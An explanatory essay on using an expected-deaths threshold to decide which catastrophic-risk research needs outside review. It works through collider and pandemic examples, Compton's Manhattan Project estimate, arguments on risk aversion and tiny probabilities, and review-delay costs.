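# Expected-harm thresholds for deciding which research needs a risk review

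## What an expected-harm threshold for research is

An expected-harm threshold is a rule for deciding which research projects need an outside risk review before they start. Someone estimates the probability that a project will cause a catastrophe, multiplies it by the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and compares the result with a number fixed beforehand. If the result is larger, the project goes to reviewers. Otherwise, the researchers proceed under the safety rules that already apply to them.

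Such a rule only matters in the few fields where one experiment could, in principle, kill people far outside the laboratory. Physicists have argued in these terms about particle colliders, and biologists have done so about viruses that could start a pandemic. More recently, companies and regulators have begun to ask similar questions about large AI models. The calculations here use an example threshold of 10,000 expected deaths, called the 10,000-death line. No government, funder or laboratory appears to have adopted this figure.

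### Expected deaths

A project's expected deaths are the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the deaths it would cause. For a single catastrophe that has probability p and would kill N people, this is p × N. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 50 million. The total is 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 expected deaths, and most of it comes from the accident that is a hundred times less likely.

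Expected deaths are an average over an experiment's possible results, weighted by probability. The word "expected" is a bit misleading, because the average may match none of those results. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out that an experiment with a small risk is expected, in the everyday sense, to kill nobody, since that is the most likely result. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) equates a 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths to 100 certain deaths, and the same risk of losing the whole human population to more than 700,000.

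Other writers use the same quantity under other names. In risk management it is severity times likelihood, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives as the usual basis for deciding what risk is acceptable in safety-critical industries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019), writing about viruses that escape from laboratories, calls it "likelihood-weighted fatalities". Its example for one laboratory in one year comes to 8,700 if the virus is about as lethal as the 1918 pandemic flu, and 109 if it is about as lethal as ordinary seasonal flu. The larger figure is just under 10,000, but two such laboratories in the same year would make 17,400. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to state whether they are adding up deaths over an experiment, a laboratory-year, a project or a research programme.

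### Review triggers and acceptance limits

People can use an expected number of deaths in two different ways, and can easily switch between them without noticing.

A review trigger is a level of risk above which someone must examine a project before it goes ahead. An acceptance limit is a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, or may go ahead only after someone makes it safer. The 10,000-death line is a review trigger, so reviewers might approve a project with 50,000 expected deaths if the benefits were large enough, and refuse one with 10,500.

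The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps separate numbers for roughly these two purposes for contaminated land. EPA's *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs) Frequent Questions* describes screening levels for individual chemicals. A site below these levels generally needs no further study, while a site at or above them may warrant further study, "but not necessarily cleanup". A second, generally higher set of levels guides decisions about removing contamination. These are closer to acceptance limits, though EPA may still act below them or hold off above them. On its screening-level page, EPA tells users not to treat those levels as cleanup standards.

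Writers on AI use "threshold" for both acceptance limits and triggers for closer review. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and they note that it can take the form of an expected value. They want thresholds on computing power to serve only as a first filter, for finding the models that deserve a closer look. Computing power is easy to measure early on, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of this kind, putting stricter requirements on the providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

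The distinction holds even without a numerical threshold. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, discusses the American judge Richard Posner's proposal for a federal board that would review every project in listed fields and forbid those that posed an "undue risk". A project's field would trigger the review, and the findings would determine whether the board forbade it. The bioethicist Nir Eyal (2023) also names a trigger for review without giving a figure in his title, *All research that might result in a pandemic must undergo external review*.

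Mistakenly placing a harmless project above a review trigger causes some delay and takes some of the reviewers' time, whereas mistakenly placing it above an acceptance limit stops the research or makes it more expensive. A trigger can therefore rest on a cruder estimate, and it should be well below the acceptance limit. If it were above the limit, some projects would be too dangerous to permit, yet nobody would be required to review them.

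### The 10,000-death line

For an event that would kill N people, expected deaths reach the line at a probability of 10,000 ÷ N.

| Deaths if the event happens | Probability at which expected deaths reach 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1.25 in a million |

Research needs a review if its probability of harm is above the one in the right-hand column. In the last row, the decision depends on whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or two in a million, and estimates that precise are hard to make.

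At the other end of the scale, an event that kills fewer than 10,000 people cannot reach the threshold at any probability. An experiment that was certain to kill 9,000 people would not need review, while one with a two-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would. The rule would be indefensible as a complete safety policy. It is tolerable only if other rules already stop the first experiment, and they generally would. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation remarks that no institutional review board (a committee that vets research on human subjects) would approve a project that might kill hundreds or thousands of people unless the board was virtually certain that nothing would escape.

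The Cassini probe is a real example of the gap. NASA launched it to Saturn in 1997, powered by about 72 pounds of plutonium-238, on a route that took it back past the Earth in 1999. Critics feared that a small navigation error would make it burn up in the atmosphere and spread the plutonium. Johnson recounts that NASA put the chance of this at less than one in a million, and that its environmental statement implied about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if it happened. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was a fairer figure, and Ernest Sternglass, a professor of radiological physics, suggested 40 million. With NASA's death toll, Cassini would have stayed below the threshold of 10,000 expected deaths even if the accident had been certain. With Sternglass's, it would have reached the threshold at a probability of 1 in 4,000, but at NASA's probability his toll gives at most 40 expected deaths.

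So this rule would have required a review only if someone doubted NASA's probability as well as its death toll. There was some reason to doubt the probability. NASA had put the chance of a software error sending Cassini off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after the probe passed the Earth safely, the agency lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because part of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

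A similar-looking figure appears in the debate on AI companies' safety policies, but as a cut-off on N alone. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) asks whether an event should count as catastrophic at 10,000 deaths, at 100,000 or higher. An event with a 50% chance of causing 12,000 deaths would be above a 10,000-death cut-off, but its 6,000 expected deaths would be below the expected-harm threshold.

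### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number for a risk of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists wondered whether the heat of the explosion might start fusion in the air's nitrogen or the sea's hydrogen and burn up the planet. According to Nautilus, which follows Arthur Compton's later account, J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her report that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporising the earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculation gave slightly less, and the project continued.

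AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* turns this into expected deaths. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 deaths, which is below the 10,000-death line. With today's 8 billion people, the same probability comes to 24,000, well above the line. Expected deaths at this probability exceed 10,000 once the population passes 3.3 billion, which happened in the 1960s.

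Compton's number was an acceptance limit, since he would have stopped if the risk were above it. A threshold for review should be lower than an acceptance limit, but the 10,000-death line is higher than Compton's. In 1945, a bomb test with a four-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would have carried 9,200 expected deaths. Compton would have refused to accept that risk, yet the test would have fallen below the line and needed no review.

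Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that the three-in-a-million figure meant anything. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived it in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," as Inside Science reports. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination, but he thought the calculations had settled the question. A 1946 report by three project scientists found that a heated patch of air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction could not sustain itself.

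The figure's origin is still unclear. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reports Bethe as saying that Buck misunderstood Compton. (Horgan also gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, which would mean fewer than 800 expected deaths in 1945.) In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent found no risk estimate in the 1946 report, nor anything from which to derive one, although the report does mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than assumed. Kent still thinks that Compton probably said what Buck reported, because Compton never corrected it. Compton lived for another three years and, according to AI Impacts, was still lecturing in the month before he died. His silence is fairly weak evidence,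 but he would have had good reason to complain if he had been misquoted as accepting a known risk of human extinction.

Bethe's objection weakens the estimate more than the limit. Someone can coherently set a limit of three in a million even if no calculation will ever yield a number to compare with it, but they cannot then claim that the project met the limit.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent was writing after two groups of physicists had published reports on whether a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, could destroy the Earth. Nobody had settled how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed, so there was no agreed standard to compare the reports' numbers with. Kent called this an "obvious and fundamental question" that seemed never to have been seriously examined. In practice the answer depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the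 laboratory's managers chose to consult. Those scientists were experts in physics with no particular training in risk, and the public had no reason to share their standards.

Kent asked for acceptable levels of risk to be generally agreed before any particular experiment was under consideration, and for research into whether an experiment could meet them to begin well in advance. He wanted the debates to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. He did not expect everyone to agree on one figure, but he thought publishing a range of carefully argued opinions would be progress. He guessed that most people would reject a collider certain to kill more than about ten people. By that standard, a review trigger of 10,000 is far too high to be useful.

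Thirteen years later Johnson found that American law still left federal agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments. He contrasts this with the regulation of private companies, where the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often step in over a one-in-a-million risk of one death. He doubts that an agency can be objective about a programme it wants to run, and he would let courts review such decisions.

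When the threshold is fixed early, interested parties such as laboratories cannot change it, but they can still lower their estimates of the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues write that risk thresholds prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but may reward artificially low risk estimates. Kent's condition about people with no stake therefore has to cover whoever estimates p and N as well as whoever chooses the threshold.

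## Whether expected deaths are the right measure

A threshold fixed in advance is only useful if it applies to the right quantity. Kent defends expected deaths by first asking how many people an experiment could be certain to kill and still go ahead, a question people can answer without any theory of risk. He then argues that a small probability p of killing the whole population of N people is at least as bad as the certain deaths of p × N people.

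### Kent's argument from certain deaths

Kent's example is the Brookhaven collider. One of the two groups of physicists who studied it put its chance of destroying the Earth, over ten years of running, below 2 in 100 million. This is a risk bound, meaning that if the physicists' reasoning is right, the true probability is no higher and may be zero. A typical American has about the same chance of being killed by a shark in any given year, and most people are comfortable with that risk. But with about 6 billion people then alive, the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, which sounds much worse.

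To show that 120 deaths is the fairer description, write C(n) for the cost to society of an event that kills n people. The argument then has four steps:

1. A community should not seek out risk. So a probability p of killing N people is at least as bad as a certain cost of p × C(N).
2. The cost per death does not fall as the number of deaths rises. So C(N) ÷ N is at least as large as C(E) ÷ E, for any E smaller than N.
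3. Let E be p × N. It follows that p × C(N) is at least C(E), so the gamble is at least as bad as E certain deaths.
4. If E certain deaths would make the experiment unacceptable, the gamble is unacceptable too.

Kent thinks it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He concludes that a risk as high as the bound would also have been unacceptable. He does not claim that the risk was that high, but he objects to people finding the bound reassuring by itself. Anyone who would refuse to go ahead if the probability were exactly 2 in 100 million should not be reassured to learn that it is no more than that.

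He supports the first step with examples about money. People buy insurance although the insurer expects to profit from them, and investors want higher returns from riskier investments. These examples are weaker than they look, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has plenty, and nothing similar is obviously true of deaths. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, in standard decision theory, risk aversion is just this kind of decline in how much each further unit matters. On that theory the first two steps are the same, and the argument depends on whether the six-billionth death matters as much as the first, which it's hard to see why it wouldn't.

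Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Probing the Improbable*. Some people think we should evaluate a risk by its expected loss, and others think we should add something for risk aversion. On either view, a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, so a probability p of killing 6.5 billion people is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths.

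Expected deaths are a minimum estimate of how bad a project's risk is. A figure above 10,000 therefore makes a review easy to justify, but a lower figure alone does not show that a review is unnecessary, because the risk could be worse than the figure suggests.

Someone who is risk-seeking about deaths can reject the floor. They would rather take a 1-in-800,000 chance of human extinction than accept 10,000 certain deaths, although the expected number of deaths is the same. I suspect this preference is fairly common, since the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody. Kent says most experts would agree with him, but he cites no survey of experts or the public.

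### Catastrophe aversion

The floor does not require catastrophe aversion, which means treating one event that kills N people as worse than N separate deaths. But even mild catastrophe aversion makes a large difference. If the badness of an event grows as the number of deaths to the power 1.2, doubling the deaths makes it about 2.3 times as bad. A 1.25-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, which is exactly at the 10,000-death line, is then as bad as one event certain to kill about 96,000.

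The same formula gives odd results for smaller accidents. One accident that kills 1,000 people would count as much as nearly 4,000 separate deaths, so a regulator who followed the formula would let 3,900 people die separately to prevent the accident, even though each of them loses as much as each of its victims. Some regulators nevertheless build a similar aversion to large accidents into F–N curves, the graphs they use to limit how often accidents of each size may happen.

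Catastrophe aversion is easier to defend for events that could destroy whole societies, because they cause losses beyond the deaths. Kent mentions the other species that would die with us and the loss of almost the entire record of human culture. But listing such losses separately would be clearer than accounting for them with an exponent, since reviewers could then argue about each one.

### Multiplying by the world's population

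Alvaro de Rujula led a panel that examined the question for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Kent, he told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk bound by the world's population. Kent treats the remark as a sign of how little some scientists know about risk analysis, but de Rujula could have meant a few better things.

He could have meant that a bound is not an estimate. That is true, so 120 is a ceiling on the collider's expected deaths, not a forecast. But a ceiling is still informative, and de Rujula's group had offered the bound to the public as "safe and stringent". A bound reliable enough to reassure people can also be used to calculate expected deaths.

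Or he could have meant that 120 deaths is not a possible result, since the collider would kill either nobody or everybody. We can test this with a machine that is certain to kill 120 people. Suppose we exchange it for one with a 50% chance of killing 240, then for one with a 25% chance of killing 480, and so on. After about 26 exchanges, the machine has a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion. Anyone who thinks the last machine is much safer than the first has to say which exchange made it safer. The shark comparison fails for a similar reason. If a company exposed 6 billion people to separate risks of 2 in 100 million each, it would kill about 120 of them. The collider exposes each person to the same risk, and it would be strange to take that risk less seriously because everyone would die together.

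The most promising version of the objection is that expected value is a good guide only when similar gambles are repeated many times. The traditional reason for using it is that the average result over many such gambles will very probably be close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this argument only works for some sequences of gambles. Laboratory accidents recur, so a funder with hundreds of laboratories can expect something like the average. Extinction can happen only once, so its losses can't average out in this way, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per collider, it would take tens of millions of colliders to make it likely.

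Another defence of expected values applies even to a single gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But the theorem does not determine how much worse six billion deaths are than one, so it supports multiplying by the number of deaths only when combined with Kent's second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion and unbounded value among the four major challenges to it.

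De Rujula therefore had some reason to doubt that an average is the right guide to a single gamble with the whole world, but multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the population isn't absurd.

### Benefits

Critics pointed out to Kent that expected deaths measure only harm, and that no risk is worth taking without some benefit. He thought the criticism was partly fair, but replied that the comparison with certain deaths already allows for benefits. People who say they would not accept a collider that was certain to kill 120 people say so knowing that it would also advance physics.

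This reply works for colliders because nobody expects them to save many lives. Kent concedes that an experiment might have a small chance of leading to a discovery that helps enormous numbers of people, and that this chance could exceed the chance of catastrophe. It might equally lead to a harmful discovery. He insists only that benefits cannot make a risk negligible, though they can make it worth taking. The collider's defenders had not claimed that the benefits made the risk worth taking.

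The criticism that expected deaths leave out a project's benefits is much more serious for an acceptance limit than for a review trigger. An acceptance limit might ban a project that would save a million lives, whereas a review trigger only sends the project to reviewers, who can weigh its benefits. Subtracting the benefits before deciding whether to review would be a mistake, because the researchers who made the grandest claims for their work would then be the most likely to avoid review.

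A review can still cause deaths by delaying useful research. Suppose a vaccine project would save 1,000 lives a month once complete, and a review delays it by three months. That delay leads to 3,000 deaths. If the project carries 12,000 expected deaths, the review is worth the delay only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of removing the danger. If research of this kind triggers a review, the reviewers need to work quickly or be able to examine the risky part while the rest continues.

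### Future generations

Human extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Kent makes a deliberately crude estimate of how many people this is. He supposes a steady population of 10 billion, lives of 100 years, and a billion more years in which the Earth is habitable:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

He leaves out the possibility of people settling other planets, which would make the number larger. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, an experiment reaches the threshold of 10,000 expected deaths when its chance of causing extinction is 1 in 10 trillion. If only people alive today are counted, the chance has to be 1.25 in a million, about 12 million times higher.

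In practice, no one can show that a risk is below 1 in 10 trillion, except perhaps by showing that it is physically impossible. Almost any project for which someone could describe a route to extinction would therefore need a review. This may be a good rule, but it would no longer be an expected-harm threshold, because the estimate would make no difference to which of these projects are reviewed.

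Counting future lives would also raise the expected harm of disasters smaller than extinction. *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts the aim of minimising expected deaths with that of protecting humanity's long-term potential. People who adopt the second aim often concentrate on extinction alone. The post argues that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions might also do permanent damage, because civilisation might not fully recover, and that such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction (with the possible exception of those involving AI). Suppose a pandemic that killed 500 million people had a 1-in-1,000 chance of eventually leading to extinction. On Kent's figure, this chance adds 10¹⁴ expected lives lost, or 200,000 times the direct deaths.

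There is very little evidence about the chance of recovery. By GiveWell's figures, the 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed roughly 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but that was centuries before industrial society. Including future lives therefore makes the result depend almost entirely on a guessed probability.

Whether to include them is also a moral question. Kent would, because he sees no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive today to an unknown person in the future, and because he thinks our lives matter largely as part of a continuing history. He also cites British radiation guidelines that give future people at least as much protection as present ones. The guidelines support his view less than he suggests, because they protect people who will exist from getting ill. It's a further step to say that people who never exist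 have lost something, and Kent admits that it is difficult to say who suffers this loss.

He offers a test, which is to ask whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed habitable. People who answer yes already place a high value on future lives. Kent did not know which answer most people would give, and public policy would have to rest on that answer. A review trigger can avoid the issue more easily than an acceptance limit can, by counting only present deaths and adding a separate rule for plausible routes to extinction.

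### Very small probabilities

Russell (2021) describes a more general problem in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any bad outcome is less bad than a tiny chance of some sufficiently extreme disaster. Someone who accepts it will make large sacrifices to prevent disasters that almost certainly won't happen.

If the 10,000-death threshold counts only people alive today, it avoids the extreme form of this problem, because no risk with a probability below 1.25 in a million can reach it. Including future lives lowers this minimum to 1 in 10 trillion, and it falls further as the assumed future population grows. Tiny probabilities are therefore mostly a concern if the threshold includes future lives or is set much lower.

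One proposal is to treat any probability below a cut-off as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Its appeal is clearest in Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for some money. He is almost certainly lying, but if you maximize expected utility, even a minute chance that he is honest means you should pay him, provided the reward is large enough.

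The worst problem with probability cut-offs is that the result depends on how the assessor divides up the possibilities. Suppose a laboratory holds ten viruses, each with a 1-in-200,000 chance of escaping and killing a billion people. The total chance is about 1 in 20,000, which makes 50,000 expected deaths. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, an assessor who considers each virus separately will ignore all ten, while one who considers "a virus escapes" as a single event will count them all. Researchers who wanted to avoid review would soon learn to split a risk into parts that each fall below the cut-off. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories of this kind cannot avoid depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

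Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix they call tail discounting. It adds together the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one before applying the cut-off, so the ten viruses count as one risk. The most extreme outcomes then serve only to break ties. But this would exclude the very cases a catastrophe threshold is meant to find. With the same cut-off, a 1-in-200,000 chance of human extinction would have almost no weight, despite its 40,000 expected deaths. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities are open to "money pumps", sequences of choices that look reasonable individually but together guarantee a loss.

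Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks in any case. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems worth accepting, but after 50,000 of them the man's chance of living even another day is less than 1 in 10²¹.

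To refuse, he has to say at some point that no increase in the prize, however large, is worth a tiny reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call accepting every exchange recklessness. They show that any theory must have one of three flaws: it is timid, it is reckless, or it denies that "better than" is transitive. They also construct a parallel problem for losses, in which someone who wants to avoid recklessness must sometimes choose an enormously larger disaster because it is very slightly less likely. They find this especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Hayden Wilkinson makes a related point in a summary of his *In Defence of Fanaticism*. If a sure gain always beats any gain at some tiny probability, then between certainty and that probability there must be two neighbouring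 probabilities where the minute difference between them outweighs any difference in the size of the gain.

None of this settles how policy should treat one-in-a-million risks. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill observe that people wear seatbelts and helmets against risks of about this size, and no one calls them fanatics. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices at the same odds. That seems right to me, and it helps the case for a review trigger, because a few weeks of expert time is a small sacrifice, closer to wearing a seatbelt than to giving up the journey.

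A cruder form of the objection is that if tiny risks count, nobody may do anything, because no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two expected losses cancel out.

The reply depends on there being no known mechanism. For the collider, physicists had described one in some detail, in which a particle of "strange matter" might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. They had no comparable account of how leaving the collider switched off would do this. The losses do not obviously cancel, so someone has to estimate the probability. For research that might prevent disasters as well as cause them, reviewers have to compare specific mechanisms on both sides.

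### Who bears the risk

Two projects can have the same expected deaths but expose each person to very different risks. Suppose one has a 50% chance of killing all 20,000 inhabitants of a town, and another has a 1.25-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Both come to 10,000 expected deaths, but each inhabitant of the town faces a risk 400,000 times higher than each person faces in the second case. The inhabitants could reasonably complain that they bear nearly all of the danger for other people's benefit.

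Consent also matters. Mountaineers may accept a high risk of death for themselves, and a researcher might knowingly work with a virus that could kill her, but their consent doesn't cover the people around them. Kent imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year "who had made no choice to accept the extra risk". He doubts that anyone would sympathise if the industry pointed out that far more people die of natural causes. Its death toll matches the 10,000-death line, but most people would call the industry intolerable rather than just in need of a review.

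Reviewers can ask who is in danger and whether those people agreed, but only about projects that reach review. If the chance of destroying the town were 40%, expected deaths would be 8,000 and there would be no review. To catch such projects, the measure needs a second trigger based on the risk to the most exposed people. The British radiation guidelines that Kent discusses do something like this by applying their limits to the small group whose habits or location put them most at risk.

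The lack of consent is harder to fix, because a laboratory can ask its staff, and perhaps its town, but not 8 billion people. The nearest substitute is a decision by people who represent the public and have no stake in the project. This is a reason to have outside review at all, and it applies to a project with 9,000 expected deaths as well as to one with 11,000.

### Written reasons beside the numbers

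American lawyers have faced the same difficulties over how government agencies should analyse extreme risks. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposes that agencies start with a quantified comparison of costs and benefits, and also give a qualitative case whenever the result relies on uncertain, very low probabilities of very large losses. He wanted this added to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations.

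Phillips-Robins first argues against giving up on numbers. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think we mislead ourselves when we put probabilities on pandemics or nuclear annihilation. Phillips-Robins answers that an official who must choose a policy, even a policy of doing nothing, will act as if some probability were true, so it's better to state it. This shows that a decision implies some judgement about likelihood, but I don't think it shows that the judgement is precise enough to compare with a threshold.

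The usual alternative is a precautionary rule that chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of users. The rule rejects the drug. But even if the hidden danger would kill 5 million people, expected deaths would be only 50, and an official who compared that with the thousands of lives the drug would probably save would approve it. The rule is even less helpful when both options could end in catastrophe, as with research on new pathogens, which might cause the next pandemic or provide the means to stop it.

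He also rejects arbitrary probability cut-offs, which some agencies use and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed. He suggests that a 0.01% chance of a nuclear power plant accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. An official can only set the right cut-off for each by considering how many people would die, so they might as well multiply that number by the probability.

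But multiplying probability by harm can also go wrong, because many catastrophic risks have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some standard assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected cost of climate change infinite, which would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has to avoid the worst. Capping the possible loss, for example at the loss from human extinction, makes the expected cost finite. The result then depends heavily on the cap, much as the 10,000-death line depends on whether 8 billion or 10¹⁷ lives are at stake.

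Phillips-Robins therefore treats the numbers as a guide to which way policy should lean. He also thinks extraordinary estimates should make officials suspicious of the analysis. A claim that a programme will save ten lives is plausible, but a claim that it will save billions often means someone has made a mistake. On some models of how people should update their beliefs, the probability that a claim is true falls faster than its stakes rise, so its expected value goes down. This approach works well for the stranger in Pascal's Mugging but less well for pandemics, which have killed tens of millions of people.

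For a research project, the written case would describe how the catastrophe could happen, what would have to go wrong first, and which of those steps the estimate depends on. Other experts can check this more easily than a bare figure such as one in a million. Phillips-Robins draws on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who argues that having to give reasons improves decisions and makes officials more accountable. Phillips-Robins does not test this on catastrophic risks, and a fluent account can make a poor estimate more persuasive. Asking for reasons also brings back some of the discretion that a fixed threshold removes. Still, a funder that adopted the 10,000-death threshold would do well to ask for written reasons from projects that fall just below it, because otherwise no reviewer would look at how the researchers arrived at an estimate of 9,000.

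## How the size of the threshold could be derived

Choosing a threshold of 10,000 expected deaths rather than 100 or a million needs a reason. The most natural one is based on how much a review costs and how much it delays useful research. A review is worth having if it prevents more deaths than it causes.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a project carries E expected deaths. A review of it costs C, measured in lives, and has a probability r of averting the harm. On average the review saves r × E lives, so it is worth doing when r × E is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r gives the break-even rule:

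E > C ÷ r

Say a review costs $1 million, and society is willing to spend $10 million to save one life. The cost of the review is then equivalent to 0.1 lives. If r is also 0.1, the review is worth doing for any project with more than 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 expected death.

Suppose the review also delays the project by three months, and the project would save 4,000 lives a year once complete. The delay would result in 1,000 additional deaths, so the reviewers' fees are negligible by comparison. With r still at 0.1, the review breaks even at 1,000 ÷ 0.1 = 10,000 expected deaths.

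The 10,000-death threshold is therefore about right for research that would save thousands of lives a year, but about ten thousand times too high for research that would save none. Very little research saves 4,000 lives a year, and nobody expects a collider to. On these figures, a collider should go to review at about one expected death, which is well below the about ten certain deaths that Kent guessed most people would accept from a collider.

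*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggests that funders convert a project's expected harm into money and add it to the cost of the grant, either as an insurance premium or as a charge set by a central body. Grant reviewers would then decide, as they do now, whether the science is worth the cost. At $10 million per life, a project with 10,000 expected deaths would carry a charge of $100 billion. Reviewers would reject any grant at that cost, yet a project with a charge of $99 billion would fall below the 10,000-death threshold for a risk review.

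They prefer a price partly because the benefits of research are much harder to estimate than its risks. When the US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly), the study quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. The break-even formula needs a number for the benefits, because the cost of a delay depends on how many lives the research would save. A funder would probably have to set C for a whole category of research rather than for each project.

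### What reviews cost

Most of the evidence about the cost of review comes from institutional review boards (IRBs), whose direct costs are small. Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman* reports a study of major American medical centres in which a review cost about $400 at high-volume centres and $600 at low-volume ones. At $10 million per life and r = 0.1, a $600 review breaks even at 0.0006 expected deaths. A serious examination of a pandemic experiment would need far more expert time, but even a $100 million review would break even at 100 expected deaths. Direct costs alone would justify a threshold of 10,000 only if each review cost $10 billion.

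Delay is the more serious burden. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, cites a large multi-site study in which a central board took a median of 216 days to approve the research, counting from the first planning call. He also cites a "Real-Time IRB" that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* gives an average of 161 days for protocols that needed both local and national approval.

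Here is what each of these delays would do to the threshold, for research that would save 4,000 lives a year, with r = 0.1:

| Review | Days | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real-Time IRB" | 19 | 210 | 2,100 |
| Ordinary turnaround in the same study | 63 | 690 | 6,900 |
| New South Wales average | 77 | 840 | 8,400 |
| Mozambique, local and national | 161 | 1,760 | 17,600 |
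| Central board, from first call | 216 | 2,370 | 23,700 |

Making reviews faster would therefore directly lower the threshold, and they could probably be faster. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols sent to multiple boards. No board objected to either, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, so much of the waiting can't have reflected how dangerous the studies were.

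Reviewers don't cause all of the delay. In New South Wales, the researchers had the application for 32 of the 77 days, presumably while they made changes. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found that boards took an average of 14 days to approve a low-risk study, after the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit it.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Pearce is campaigning for terminally ill patients to have more say over the risks they take, and he reports that one of his critics, Min-Fu Tsan, denies there is any evidence that boards delay trials. Silberman and Kahn reviewed the evidence in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards* and concluded that the boards do impose a burden, but that the data are too limited to estimate its size.

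### Lives lost to delay

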